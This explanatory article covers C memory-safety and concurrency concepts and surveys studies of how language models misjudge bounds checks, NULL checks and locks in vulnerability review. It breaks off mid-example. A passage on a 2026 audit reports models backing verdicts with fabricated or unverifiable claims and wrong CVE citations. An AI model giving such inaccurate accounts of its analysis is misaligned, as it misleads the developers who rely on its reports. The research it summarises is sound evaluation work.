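# How language models misread bounds checks, locks and thread races in C systems code

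## What must a reviewer work out to know that C code is safe?

Many operating systems, device drivers and network services are written in C, a programming language from the early 1970s. They include the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers and every Android phone. Security review of such code means reading it for mistakes that could crash a machine or give an attacker control of it. People have done this work for decades, and they now give much of it to large language models (LLMs), neural networks that are trained on text and code and answer prompts in text. A model has to establish the same facts about the code as a human reviewer, and models often get them wrong.

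### Memory that C does not guard

In C, an array is a row of items of one type, and `table[i]` means the item at position `i`, counting from zero. A pointer is a variable that holds a memory address. C does not check whether `i` falls inside the array or whether a pointer leads to anything valid. The US National Security Agency's *Software Memory Safety* (2023) describes C and C++ as leaving those checks to the programmer, and cites Microsoft's finding that memory mistakes caused 70 percent of its vulnerabilities from 2006 to 2018. Languages such as Java, Python and Rust add protections, but checking every array access takes time.

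The function below returns one entry of a table. Its third and fourth lines are a bounds check, which tests that an index or length stays within the allocated memory.

```c
int read_slot(const int *table, int len, int i)
{
    if (i < 0 || i >= len)
        return -1;
    return table[i];
}
```

Here is the same function without the check.

```c
int read_slot(const int *table, int len, int i)
{
    return table[i];
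}
```

Both versions compile, and they return the same results as long as callers request only entries that exist. Suppose the table has 8 entries, numbered 0 to 7, and a caller requests entry 8. The checked version returns −1. The unchecked version reads whatever lies next in memory, and a similar function that wrote to the table would overwrite that memory. The same thing happens if the check mistakenly uses `i > len` instead of `i >= len`, because entry 8 then passes the check.

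C programmers call the result "undefined behavior", which means that the language standard places no requirement on what the program does next. *CC. Undefined Behavior*, a table from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (CMU SEI), reproduces the standard's list of such cases, which includes out-of-range array subscripts and the use of invalid pointers. In *Ghosts and Demons*, a paper for the C standards committee, Uecker (2026) counted 45 entries that the committee had voted by August 2026 to remove from the next version of the language. Those two were still on the list, and for many of the memory errors Uecker proposes a safety mode that programmers would have to switch on.

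Pointers need their own checks. A pointer can hold the special value NULL, which means that it refers to nothing, and a NULL check tests for this value before the program uses the pointer. The kernel's memory allocator returns NULL when it has no memory to give, so careful code tests the result before writing to it. A pointer can also outlive the thing it refers to. After a program frees memory, or gives it back for reuse, the old pointer still holds the same address, but another part of the program may now be storing something else there. Using memory after freeing it is called a use-after-free.

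Even with its check, `read_slot` is safe only if the caller passes the table's true length as `len` and a non-NULL `table` whose memory is still allocated.

### Threads, shared data and locks

A thread is a sequence of instructions that the machine is carrying out. A kernel runs many threads, either at once on several processors or by switching among them on one, and they share memory. Russell's *Unreliable Guide To Locking*, long part of the kernel's documentation, starts with one of the simplest things that can go wrong. Two threads each add 1 to a shared counter that stands at 5. In C this is one short statement, but the machine carries it out in three steps: read the value, add 1, and write the result back.

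| Thread A | Thread B | Counter in memory |
|---|---|---|
| reads 5 | | 5 |
| | reads 5 | 5 |
| adds 1 | | 5 |
| | adds 1 | 5 |
| writes 6 | | 6 |
| | writes 6 | 6 |

The counter should end at 7 but ends at 6. The usual fix is a lock, an object that only one thread (or one class of threads) can hold at a time. If each thread takes the lock before the read and releases it after the write, the other has to wait. The kernel has two main types of lock, spinlocks and mutexes. A thread waiting for a spinlock keeps trying until it is free, while a thread waiting for a mutex goes to sleep and wakes up later. The choice matters because some kernel code, such as the code that handles a signal from a hardware device, must never sleep.

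Ordinary C has no syntax that ties a lock to the data it protects, so programmers rely on a locking rule, a convention about which lock a thread must hold for which data. The rule is often unwritten, but sometimes it is recorded in a comment. In Russell's worked example, a small cache of named objects, the helper function `__cache_find` searches the shared list and changes a field in it without taking a lock. This is safe because every function that calls the helper takes the lock first, as required by the comment above it, "Must be holding cache_lock". Without that context, the helper looks like it has a bug. Another function in the same file, `cache_add`, fills in the fields of a new object before it takes the lock. This is also safe, because no other thread can reach the object until it is on the list.

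Russell then lets a timer or a hardware interrupt trigger a search of the cache. The mutex is now the wrong lock because code running in that context cannot sleep, so the cache needs a spinlock that also blocks interrupts on the same processor. The search logic is the same as before, but it became unsafe because of what can now call it.

### Data races and race conditions

Two terms for these faults sound alike, and even specialists mix them up, according to the computer scientist John Regehr. A data race happens when two threads access the same memory without ordering between them, and at least one writes. A race condition is a fault whose appearance depends on the order in which threads run. Many faults are both, including the lost count above. But Regehr, in *Race Condition vs. Data Race*, used a bank account to show that either can occur without the other, and the two fragments below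 simplify his examples. In the first, several threads may run this line at once, with no lock:

```c
acct->active = true;
```

That is a data race. If the only code that ever looks at the flag is an audit that runs in the evening, after all these threads have stopped, the order of the writes makes no difference, and there is no race condition. The second fragment withdraws 80 from an account:

```c
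lock(&m);  bal = acct->balance;   unlock(&m);
if (bal < 80) return -1;
lock(&m);  acct->balance -= 80;   unlock(&m);
```

Every access to the balance happens under the lock, so there is no data race. But the code releases the lock between checking the balance and subtracting from it. If the account holds 100 and two threads run this code at the same time, both may read 100 before either subtracts, leaving the balance at −60.

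Standard C treats every data race as undefined behavior, but Elver (2023) explained in *The Kernel Concurrency Sanitizer* that Linux instead uses its own memory model, a set of rules for what concurrent accesses mean. Under the definition in the Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Concurrency Sanitizer (KCSAN)*, a conflict counts as a data race only if at least one of the accesses is "plain", meaning not specially marked as concurrent. Two unlocked accesses may therefore be deliberate. Regehr pointed out that data races are easier to detect automatically than race conditions, because a tool only has to watch memory accesses. To recognize a race condition, a reviewer must know what the program is supposed to keep true (here, that nobody withdraws money that is not there).

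### Who still needs the object?

A lock controls which threads may access an object at a given moment, but it doesn't determine how long the object must exist. A thread can look up an object under a lock, release the lock and keep using the pointer while another thread deletes the object. Holding the lock for as long as any thread might need the pointer is impractical because it would block other threads that need the lock.

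One way to decide when to free a shared object is a reference count, a number stored in the object that records how many holders it has. Minyard and Hellstrom, in *Adding reference counters (krefs) to kernel objects*, say that code must raise the count before passing a pointer to another thread. Each holder lowers the count when it is done, and whichever holder brings it to zero frees the memory. If a function starts the second thread and raises the count on the next line, that thread may already have lowered the count to zero and freed the object, which the function then updates. The correct and broken versions contain the same two operations in a different order. Taking an object off a shared list needs a lock as well as a count, since the last holder could release the object after other code finds it but before that code raises the count.

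The other answer, common in Linux, is read-copy-update (RCU), which lets threads read data without a lock and delays freeing old data. It suits data that many threads read and few change. *What is RCU?*, in the Linux kernel documentation, describes the steps of an update. The updating thread makes a changed copy and switches the shared pointer to it, so that new readers find only the new version. It waits until all readers that started before the switch have finished, then frees the old version. Readers mark the beginning and end of their work with `rcu_read_lock()` and `rcu_read_unlock()`. Despite its name, `rcu_read_lock()` does not keep other threads out.

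Much correct kernel code reads shared data without a conventional lock by using read-copy-update (RCU), which marks the start and end of each read with `rcu_read_lock()` and `rcu_read_unlock()`. Code that fetches a pointer between these calls and uses it after the second may be using freed memory. The Linux kernel documentation's *Review Checklist for RCU Patches* allows this only if a lock or a reference count began protecting the data before the second call. It also notes that RCU does not protect writers from one another, so they still need a lock or some equivalent.

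### Counting the orders

An interleaving is one possible order in which the steps of several threads are carried out. For two threads the number of interleavings follows from a short argument. If each thread has n steps, a combined run has 2n places. Choose which n of them belong to thread A, and everything else is fixed, because each thread's own steps stay in sequence. The number of choices is

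(2n)! / (n!)²

*Solutions for Exercises, Week 2* (2024), from a programming course at the Technical University of Denmark, lists all ten orders in which the steps of a three-step thread and a two-step thread can run. With three steps each, as in the shared counter, there are 20 orders, and only the 2 in which one thread finishes before the other starts produce the right answer. With ten steps each there are 184,756. With a hundred there are around 10⁵⁹, by the count in *Variable and Thread Bounding for Systematic Testing of Multithreaded Programs* (Bindal, Bansal and Lal, 2012). Even this is too low for real machines, because the formula assumes that each thread's steps take effect in the order the programmer wrote them, and compilers and processors rearrange them.

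Nobody checks such code by going through every order in which the threads' steps could run, and most faults can be found without doing so. Bindal and colleagues built their testing method on the hypothesis that a typical concurrency bug involves one or two variables and two to four threads. They cited an earlier study in which 66% of the non-deadlock bugs examined involved a single variable. In another study, every known bug in a set of real applications showed up with at most two forced switches between threads. Even with only two switches, four threads of 10,000 steps allow on the order of 10⁹ schedules, which is still a large space to search blindly.

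A human reviewer narrows down which thread interleavings to check by asking which data both threads touch, which lock protects it, and where one thread could run between the other's steps. *Effective Technical Reviews* (2024) describes a group method in which one person plays devil's advocate and decides when to suspend the program thread being traced, and the others must then follow a different one. Ordinary desk checking, in which a reader works through the code by hand, does not account for changes that other threads make to shared structures.

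### Connecting facts that lie apart

In *To Err Is Machine*, Steenhoek, Rahman and colleagues (2024) divide detecting a vulnerability into three steps: locating the relevant statements, understanding what each one does, and connecting the facts. In one of their examples, a function allocates a buffer for text and later reads the last character, at position length minus one. Each line is reasonable on its own, but if the user supplies an empty string, the length is 0 and the program reads position −1. The fix checks the length first. In another example, one line sets a pointer in a chain of records to NULL, and a later loop follows that pointer, with nothing in between to prevent this.

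Those facts are within one function, but the fact that decides whether `__cache_find` is safe is in its callers. For an object under RCU, the deciding fact may be in the code that frees the object, possibly in another file by another author. Whole-program context means the callers, called functions, types and conventions outside the code being read. Without it, a reviewer has to guess whether the callers hold the lock, and a wrong guess can lead them to report a flaw that doesn't exist or miss a real one.

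How much context a language model has depends on how people use it. The older way is to paste in code and ask for a single answer. Steenhoek and colleagues tested models this way, on functions that averaged 168 lines, and the models could see only the prompt. The other way is to run the model as an agent, which can search files, run tools and work over many steps. An agent that comes across `__cache_find` can look up every caller and check whether each one takes the lock. It may still look in the wrong place or misread what it finds, but it does not have to guess. Results from one kind of use are therefore weak evidence about the other.

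### How to score a reviewer

Suppose a test contains 50 functions with a known flaw and a repaired version of each. A reviewer, human or machine, judges each of the 100 functions separately. The reviewer reports a flaw in 40 of the flawed functions and 30 of the repaired ones, and judges both versions correctly in 15 of the 50 pairs.

| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | share of the real flaws that the reviewer finds | 40 of 50 = 80% |
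| False positives | reports of a flaw that is not there | 30 |
| False discovery rate | share of the reports that are false positives | 30 of 70 = 43% |
| Hit rate on sound code | share of the sound functions that the reviewer passes | 20 of 50 = 40% |
| Balanced accuracy | mean of the hit rates on flawed and sound code | (80% + 40%) / 2 = 60% |
| Pairs right | share of pairs with both versions judged correctly | 15 of 50 = 30% |

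A reviewer can get perfect recall by reporting a flaw in everything, but would score only 50% on balanced accuracy, the same as a coin toss. Steenhoek and colleagues chose balanced accuracy over F1, another common score, because F1 can be higher for models that often answer "vulnerable".

A paired test shows a model the flawed and the repaired version of the same function. The two versions may differ by a single line or operator, so a general impression that the code looks risky will not tell them apart. A reviewer who reports every version as flawed gets no pairs right, and one who tosses a coin for each version gets both right in 25% of pairs, so the 30% in the table is a poor result.

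The false discovery rate depends on how common flaws are in the code under review. Half the functions in the example are flawed, but flaws are much rarer in real code. If the same reviewer checks 1,000 functions of which 10 are flawed, and its detection and false alarm rates stay the same, it finds 8 of the flaws and raises 594 false alarms on the 990 sound functions. Its recall is still 80% and its balanced accuracy still 60%, but its false discovery rate rises from 43% to 99%.

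## How often do models overlook bounds and NULL checks?

A reviewer who overlooks a check will report a flaw in sound code. Steenhoek and colleagues counted how often language models do this. They chose 14 models that ranked among the best at writing code in March 2024, including GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro and open models such as Code Llama and StarCoder2. They tested the models on SVEN, a collection of 386 flawed C and C++ functions from real projects, each paired with its repaired version. Other researchers had found 94% of SVEN's labels to be accurate, whereas many similar collections contain sound code mislabeled as vulnerable.

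The team tried seven ways of prompting. In the simplest, they asked the model whether the function was buggy. In others, they first showed it worked examples, such as flawed functions next to their repairs, published descriptions of known flaws, or step-by-step proofs from a static analyzer (a program that inspects code without running it).

### Verdicts close to a coin toss

No combination of model and prompt scored more than 5 points above the 50% balanced accuracy expected from random guessing. StarCoder2 scored highest, at 54.5%. GPT-4 scored 52.9%, although it solved 87% of the problems in both a standard code-writing test and a school mathematics test. The models also scored only 42% to 67% on textbook examples that averaged 25 lines, so the length of real functions was not the main obstacle.

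The paired results were worse. On average, the models gave the flawed and repaired versions of a function the same verdict in 69.7% of pairs. They judged both versions correctly in 16.3% of pairs, well below the 25% expected from random guessing, and both incorrectly in 14.0%. When the two verdicts differed, they were correct in 54% of cases (16.3 out of 30.3), so the repair had almost no influence on which version the models judged to be flawed.

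### Half of the explanations got the check wrong

To find out why, three raters read 300 of the models' explanations, which covered 100 of the shortest functions in SVEN. They marked false statements about the code and agreed 86% of the time. For each feature, the table shows how many of the responses that discussed it were wrong about it.

| Feature of the code | Responses with an error |
|---|---|
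| Bounds or NULL check | 80 of 159 (50%) |
| String operation | 3 of 29 (10%) |
| Arithmetic | 8 of 96 (8%) |
| Pointer operation | 9 of 147 (6%) |
| Allocating or freeing memory | 4 of 81 (5%) |
| Array index | 1 of 60 (2%) |

All of these errors occur in the first two reasoning steps, locating and understanding the relevant statements. About 43% of the responses contained at least one. In 9%, the model failed at the last step, connecting the facts. Half of those responses drew a conclusion that did not follow, and half contradicted themselves. More general faults, such as describing code that was not there, appeared in 10%. The raters found no errors in 44%.

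Of the warnings that discussed a check, 50% were wrong about it. This is not the rate at which models overlook checks in general, because the raters read only responses with the verdict "vulnerable". That excluded every case in which a model noticed a check and judged the function safe.

One of the examples comes from the open model StarChat. The function has roughly this shape:

```c
if (p->lineinfo == NULL)
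    return 0;
...
if (p->lineinfo[oldpc] != 0)
```

StarChat warned that the last line might use a NULL pointer, but a check three lines earlier makes the function return if the pointer is NULL. A simple static analyzer finds such patterns reliably. A model can also find the check and read it backwards. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) catalogs an error in which a model took a branch that runs when `ptr == NULL` to run when `ptr != NULL`. The code StarChat was given was enough to rule out the bug, but sometimes a model needs to see more than one function. *When is LLM-Based Program Reasoning Correct?* (2026) discusses a reported buffer overflow in the data transfer tool curl, where whether the report is correct depends on code outside the function.

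The example of an arithmetic error is less convincing. GPT-4 correctly identified a check that rejects either of two user-supplied counts if it exceeds 0x7ffe. The code then adds 1 to each count and multiplies the results by each other and by the pointer size to get the allocation size. GPT-4's output included a warning that this product could still overflow 32 bits, which the raters marked as false. But with 8-byte pointers the largest product is 0x7fff × 0x7fff × 8 = 0x1FFF80008, which needs 33 bits, and Steenhoek and colleagues print only the low 32 bits of that product. The label may therefore be wrong. Removing it would lower the arithmetic count from 8 to 7 and leave the contrast with checks intact.

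### Why would a model miss a check in plain view?

Steenhoek and colleagues suspect that models overlook these checks because of their training data. A model learns mainly by predicting the next piece of text, and the source code it learns from rarely comes with a record of what happened when the code ran. It may learn that `if (p == NULL)` often comes before `return` without learning that the lines below run only when `p` is not NULL. If this is right, training on more text of the same kind should not help much.

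The team compared related models and found no correlation between size and accuracy (R² = 0.02) across models of 1.3 billion to about 45 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the usual measure of its size). Error rates also looked similar at every size when they read the responses. StarCoder2, trained on more than twice as much code as its predecessor, improved by only 4%. Fine-tuning a StarCoder2 model on known vulnerabilities (training the finished model further on those examples) made it slightly worse on an evenly split test and 1.2% better on an uneven one.

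The researchers then gave the models the missing fact. A static analyzer marked the NULL checks, the NULL assignments and the places where the code used a pointer, and the team removed incorrect marks by hand before adding the rest to the prompt. This cut errors about checks by 15% to 70% in Code Llama, MagiCoder and Mistral, but the three models still missed 23% to 67% of the checks, and their verdicts hardly improved. Missing knowledge alone seems unlikely to explain these errors, because the prompt now included a plain-English statement that the function had a NULL check, along with the line itself, and the models still failed to use that information.

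The study measured the correlation between model size and overall accuracy, so its finding about checks rests on a reading of the models' responses. The models it compared were all much smaller than the largest of the time, because companies such as OpenAI did not publish one model in different sizes. The comparison was also made too early to include reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. Steenhoek and colleagues named OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 as promising but did not test them.

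### Larger models, and models that reason first

*SV-TrustEval-C* (Li, Branco and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to a model with 405 billion parameters. It tested 11 models on 9,401 multiple-choice questions about C code. The code came from the Juliet Test Suite, a public collection of short artificial programs, to which the researchers added variants with extra branches. Some questions asked whether changing one statement would affect a function call elsewhere, which a reviewer has to know to see that a check protects an operation. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters answered 69% of these correctly, while the version with 8 billion answered 50% correctly.

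Size did help there, but it did not reduce false alarms. When Li and colleagues asked whether a program was vulnerable, the small Llama failed to label 34% of the safe programs as safe, and the large one failed on 76%. The large model also caught more of the real flaws (87% against 55%), so much of the difference is that it answered "vulnerable" more often. Five of the other models gave that answer for nearly every program, safe or not. Many models also called code unsafe when the flaw was on a branch that could never run.

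The models did much worse when the connection between a control statement and a function call was indirect. When a control statement, such as an `if`, governed the call directly, the large Llama identified the connection 88% of the time and GPT-4 did so 81% of the time. With one more step between them, those rates fell to 14% and 16%. Checks in real C code are often indirect too, for example when a check sets an error flag that a later line tests. However, Li and colleagues allowed only a very short answer, with no room to write out reasoning, and they left out o1 because of its cost.

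Wang, Jacob and colleagues (2025), in *SecureMind*, did include o1 and DeepSeek-R1 among their 10 models. Their 1,078 samples, mostly C and C++, were evenly split between flawed and sound code and came from reports published after September 2024, when the training data of the newest model ended. One sound sample contains this function body:

```c
if (wth->p != NULL) {
    g_free(wth->p);
    wth->p = NULL;
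}
```

The 405-billion-parameter Llama wrongly reported that the code freed the pointer without checking whether it was NULL. When given a different prompt that included a worked example of a flaw and its repair, the same model described the check correctly and judged the code safe. GPT-4o, at settings meant to make its answers repeatable, flagged this sample in 1 of 10 identical runs. So these models can recognize such a check, but not reliably. Irrelevant details also affected their answers. DeepSeek-R1 judged a sound program vulnerable after the team renamed the copying function `strcpy` to `vulnerable_strcpy`.

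Wang and colleagues concluded that model size helps somewhat but reasoning helps more. When asked only whether the code had a memory flaw, DeepSeek-R1 reached 52.0% accuracy, while the large Llama reached 45.1% even when told to think step by step. The test was evenly split, so 52% is still about what random guessing would score. They also tested GPT-4o on 76 published flaws in the Linux kernel. It detected 41, while CodeQL, a widely used static analyzer, detected 6. They do not report how often GPT-4o raised false alarms on this code, so the comparison shows that it had better recall but not whether it had better precision, the share of reports that are real.

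A prompt can provide some of the benefit of reasoning. *Reasoning with LLMs for Zero-Shot Vulnerability Detection* (Zibaeirad, 2025) tested models on 593 flaws from the Linux kernel, Mozilla and the virtualization software Xen. One prompt had the model analyze the code, review its reasoning and state its confidence. Answers with no clear verdict fell from 20.3% to 9.1%, and accuracy rose. Accuracy was 67.5% on flaws that became public after the models' training data ended.

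*Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that reasoning matters more than model size. The researchers gave ten models 100 short Juliet programs and counted a flaw as found only if the model also named its cause. They then rewrote the programs without changing their behavior, for instance by renaming variables and adding code that never runs. The F1 scores below combine precision and recall on a scale of 0 to 100.

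| Model | Original programs | Rewritten programs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) | 52 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion, reasoning) | 75 | 58 |
| QwQ-32B (32 billion, reasoning) | 89 | 72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (reasoning) | 69 | 23 |
| Grok-4 (reasoning) | 69 | 24 |

DeepSeek-R1 did much better than DeepSeek-V3, which is the same size, and QwQ-32B beat both with a twentieth of the parameters. But reasoning did little to keep the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 from falling when the programs were rewritten. Both models needed a prompt that named the type of flaw to look for. With that hint, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 96 on the original programs and 80 on the rewritten ones. The best models can now handle short programs if they are given such a hint, whereas the models of early 2024 did little better than guessing on them.

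Lu and colleagues also tested models on real code, which is harder. They used 114 published flaws and their repairs, and included callers and type definitions in the prompt. Even Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1 reasoned correctly about both the flawed and repaired versions in fewer than 30% of pairs. Steenhoek and colleagues checked only the verdict, which is a looser standard, so comparing the two studies' percentages does not show how much models improved. One of the most common errors was the familiar one of arguing that code is flawed while ignoring evidence against it, such as an existing check. DeepSeek-V3 did this in 109 of its 456 answers.

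The 2024 finding on pairs therefore still held for strong models of 2025, which also still tended to ignore checks. The finding that size makes no difference needs correcting, because larger models are better at tracing connections in code, though not reliably better at recognizing when a check has made code safe. None of the studies by Li, Wang and Lu repeats the count of 80 wrong explanations in 159, and the models they tested are at least a year older than those available to reviewers in late 2026, so the rate at which the newest models misdescribe checks is unknown.

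### What fine-tuning teaches

Steenhoek and colleagues fine-tuned one small model and gained almost nothing. To examine why this might happen, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models on two kinds of data in *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* The sound examples were unrelated functions in one kind and repaired versions of the flawed functions in the other. Models fine-tuned on verdicts alone scored well on the unrelated functions but raised many false alarms on the repaired ones. They had learned what kind of function tends to have flaws, and a function still looks like that kind after someone adds the missing check.

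Adding step-by-step explanations to the training data reduced the false alarms, but the models then missed more real flaws. They still misread which branches run, and they invented behavior for library functions.

Lu and colleagues got better results by rewarding their 8-billion-parameter model for a complete argument as well as a correct conclusion. The model has to set out its argument as a graph that starts from facts in the code, such as the size of a buffer, and it must link each later step to the earlier steps it depends on. Each line of argument has to end in either a confirmed flaw or a statement that existing safeguards make the code safe. When the prompt named the type of flaw, the model scored 78.9%, against 76.1% for Anthropic's much more general Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it raised about a quarter fewer false alarms than models trained by other methods. This is a single result from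 a test that the same team built, but it suggests that the 2024 conclusion about fine-tuning applies to training on verdicts, and that a model can learn to take account of checks if its training requires it to.

### Sizes and ranges

A reviewer who notices a bounds check also has to calculate which values it lets through and whether they all fit in the buffer. In 2024, raters found arithmetic errors in only 8 of 96 explanations, but this may understate the problem because they were counting false statements in prose and did not ask the models to calculate anything.

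In *CodeSense*, Roy, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran real programs, recorded the values of the variables, and had 14 models predict those values. Given a single C statement and its inputs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini were right less than 30% of the time. On blocks of three C statements, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the 14, was right less than 10% of the time. The models had the most trouble with arithmetic and function calls, and did better on comparisons, which are what bounds checks consist of.

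This seems to contradict Steenhoek and colleagues, who found far more errors about checks than about arithmetic. Part of the difference is luck, because a comparison has only two possible results, so a guess is more likely to be right than it is for a sum. The rest may be because a model can work out a comparison when the question points to it, but doesn't look for it, or forgets its effect, when judging a whole function. That would also explain why the large Llama found the NULL check in Wang and colleagues' sample with one prompt but not another.

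*CodeSense* tested models that were small or are now old, and it counted an answer only if it was exactly right. Security reviewers often need to know only whether an index may exceed 8, for example, not its exact value. In tests on Python code, the models did better when they only had to name a range, as long as the prompt included a few examples of such answers.

Results by type of flaw also suggest that models have lasting trouble with sizes. In *SecureMind*, the models did best on double frees, where a program frees the same memory twice, with an average precision of 65% and recall of 50%. For buffer overflows, both figures were 34%. Wang and colleagues explain that a double free follows a visible pattern, while an overflow often depends on user input and indirect memory access. Lu and colleagues measured how often the cause a model gave differed from the one experts had confirmed. The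 figures are averages over all ten models, including some small ones.

| Type of flaw | Wrong cause, type not named in prompt | Wrong cause, type named |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-bounds read | 64% | 58% |
| Out-of-bounds write | 62% | 61% |
| Other buffer errors | 67% | 66% |
| Use of a NULL pointer | 73% | 52% |
| Integer overflow | 56% | 56% |

Naming the type of flaw helped a great deal with NULL pointers and hardly at all with out-of-bounds writes or integer overflows. Each row covers few flaws (26 out-of-bounds reads, 10 NULL pointers, 6 integer overflows), but the pattern is plausible. Knowing to look for a NULL check is most of what a model needs to find the flaw, while finding an overflow still requires it to work through the arithmetic.

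### Checks that do not work

Models also make the opposite mistake, and in security review it is the more dangerous one. Li and Pei (2025), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part II*, studied warnings from static analyzers about the Linux kernel, where user input might reach a sensitive operation without adequate checks. When they simply asked a model whether a warning was real, it often dismissed real flaws because the code contained a check, without working out whether the check was effective. They illustrate the difficulty with a function much like this one:

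```c
int cap_length(int strict, int len)
{
    if (strict && len > MAX_LEN)
        len = MAX_LEN;
    return len;
}
```

The code appears to limit `len` to `MAX_LEN`, but it does so only if `strict` is not zero. Otherwise, it accepts a number of any size. Li and Pei suggest that models rely on the fact that code with a check is usually safe. Many static analyzers use the same shortcut.

Overlooking checks is therefore only part of the problem. A model that ignores the check in StarChat's example and one that trusts `cap_length` both fail to work out how the check affects the values that reach the next line. Telling a model to pay more attention to checks could reduce false alarms but also make it miss more real flaws.

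Li and Pei's system, BugLens, makes the model do that work in a fixed order. The model first ignores all checks and works out what would happen if an attacker could choose the value freely. If nothing harmful would happen, it drops the warning. Otherwise it finds the conditions under which the program reaches the dangerous operation, then traces the value back to its source and collects every check on the way. For each check, it must state when the check applies and what range of values remains afterwards. It decides whether the flaw is possible only after completing these steps. It can look up other kernel code as it goes.

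BugLens lowered the false discovery rate on warnings from one kernel analyzer from 90% to 28%. The 90% is the analyzer's own rate, so the comparison measures how well BugLens filters warnings, not how much it improves on a model used alone. The warnings it kept included four real flaws that human reviewers had earlier dismissed as false.

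## When a model's verdict is right, is its reasoning right?

A model can give the correct yes-or-no verdict and still explain it incorrectly. To repair the code, a developer also needs to know which line is at fault, why, and under what conditions.

Ullah, Han and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)*, gave an early example of a correct verdict with wrong reasoning. Their test function copies a user's text into a new buffer and replaces some characters with longer codes. It rejects any text of 32 or more characters and allocates 129 bytes, which allows 4 bytes per character plus one to end the text. But it replaces each ampersand with `&amp;`, which takes 5 bytes, so 31 ampersands need 156 bytes. A version of Google's PaLM 2 correctly answered that the code could write past the buffer, but it falsely explained that the code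 does not check the length of the input. A developer who believed this explanation would add a check that the function already has, and the flaw would remain.

PaLM 2 also gave the opposite verdict in one of 10 identical runs. At the recommended settings, every model that Ullah and colleagues tested for consistency changed its answer between identical runs in at least one test. Even at the setting meant to remove randomness, GPT-4 recognized the flaw in this function in 0 to 8 of 10 runs, depending on the wording of the prompt.

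Newer models also give wrong reasons for correct verdicts. Lu and colleagues tested ten models and found that 725 of their 2,394 correct verdicts (30%) came with the wrong cause. Naming the type of flaw in the prompt lowered the share from 35% to 26%. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly identified the code as vulnerable but gave a call to `sprintf` as the cause. The actual flaw was an out-of-bounds read in an earlier call to the copying function `strncpy`, which the model described as good practice. A developer who followed this report would probably rewrite the harmless `sprintf` call and leave the flaw in place.

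Some wrong explanations are less harmful than others. *VulInstruct* (2025) includes a manual analysis of 50 cases in which ReVD, a model trained on worked explanations, recognized a flawed function but failed to explain the flaw. In 30% of them it named an unrelated type of flaw, and in 26% it gave only a vague phrase like "potential memory safety issues". In another 20% it confused related types, such as out-of-bounds reads and writes, which might still lead a developer to the right line.

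### An audit of 64 pairs

The most detailed study of this problem is *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, by Boyue Caroline Hu and three colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University. They began with the 64 use-after-free flaws in SVEN, the collection that Steenhoek and colleagues used. Four models from 2026 judged the flawed and repaired versions of each function and explained their verdicts in prose. Two security experts checked the explanations.

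| Model | Correct verdicts | Right flaw type named | Repaired functions flagged | Both versions flagged | Responses with unverifiable claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60% | 16% | 49% | 44% | 19% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 13% | 38% | 33% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59% | 13% | 46% | 42% | 34% |
| Gemma 4 (26 billion parameters) | 46% | 3% | 74% | 58% | 22% |

The paper's text gives "up to 80%" for pairs with both versions flagged, but the highest value in its table is 58%.

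The table implies that GPT-5.5 flagged about 69% of the flawed functions, so it named the right type for fewer than a quarter of the flaws it detected. This test is strict because some use-after-frees result from a race condition, and a model that reported only the race might have understood the problem.

The same figures imply that GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Sonnet 5 each judged both versions correctly in 22% to 25% of pairs, no better than the 25% expected from tossing a coin for each version. They gave both versions the same verdict in 70% to 74% of pairs, close to the 69.7% for models of early 2024. But when their two verdicts differed, they were right about four times out of five, compared with 54% in the 2024 study. This suggests that when a repair changes these models' verdict, the change is now usually in the right direction. The evidence is thin, because each model gave differing verdicts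 on fewer than 20 pairs and the 2024 figure also covers other types of flaw.

### Support from outside the code

The last column of the table counts responses that relied on claims about unseen functions or the project's conventions. For example, Sonnet 5 judged the kernel function `disk_seqf_stop` safe because, by "an accepted kernel convention", its caller always passes it a valid object. But the function has a published flaw. According to *CVE-2016-7910 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the flaw arises because the stop operation can run even if the matching start operation failed. The convention does not cover that case, so it could not show that the code was safe.

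Models also cite flaws they remember from training. Each published flaw has a public identifier called a CVE, and citing a CVE number makes an explanation look well researched. Sonnet 5 cited such outside knowledge in 44% of its responses, and the experts judged 61% of those claims to be wrong. The other three models did so in at most 2% of responses, too few to calculate an error rate. The paper's text gives a range of 55% to 61% for the error rate, but its table gives only Sonnet 5's 61%.

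One of the examples of a wrong citation is doubtful. Sonnet 5 flagged both versions of the kernel function `kvm_ioctl_create_device` and cited CVE-2019-6974. Hu and colleagues call that CVE a reference-counting defect and "not a UAF" (use-after-free). But NVD's *CVE-2019-6974 Detail* describes a reference-counting mistake in this function that leads to a use-after-free. The function also had an earlier use-after-free, described in NVD's *CVE 2016 10150*. Kernel 4.8.13 fixed the earlier flaw, and 4.20.8 fixed the later one.

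If the test pair came from the earlier flaw, its "repaired" version would still contain the later one, so Sonnet 5's warning about the later flaw would have been correct, although the test counted it as a false alarm. If the pair came from the later flaw, Sonnet 5 remembered the right CVE but did not notice that the code already had the fix. Either way, the model has to find the fault in the code, because a CVE number cannot show whether a particular copy of a function is flawed.

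According to the paper's abstract, about 60% of correct verdicts came with fabricated or unverifiable claims. The table covers all responses and does not separate correct verdicts from wrong ones. In it, wrong citations and unverifiable claims together could account for about 60% of Sonnet 5's responses, but less than 30% of any other model's.

### Turning an explanation into a record

Hu and colleagues argue that prose makes such errors hard to see. Their main example is a function that removes an entry from a cache, shown here in simplified form:

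```c
void evict(struct cache *c, int id)
{
    struct entry *e = cache_lookup(c, id);
    if (e == NULL)
        return;
    cache_remove(c, id);  /* removes entry e */
    if (--e->refs == 0) {
        free(e->name);
        free(e);
    }
    audit_log("removed %s (%d)", e->name, id);
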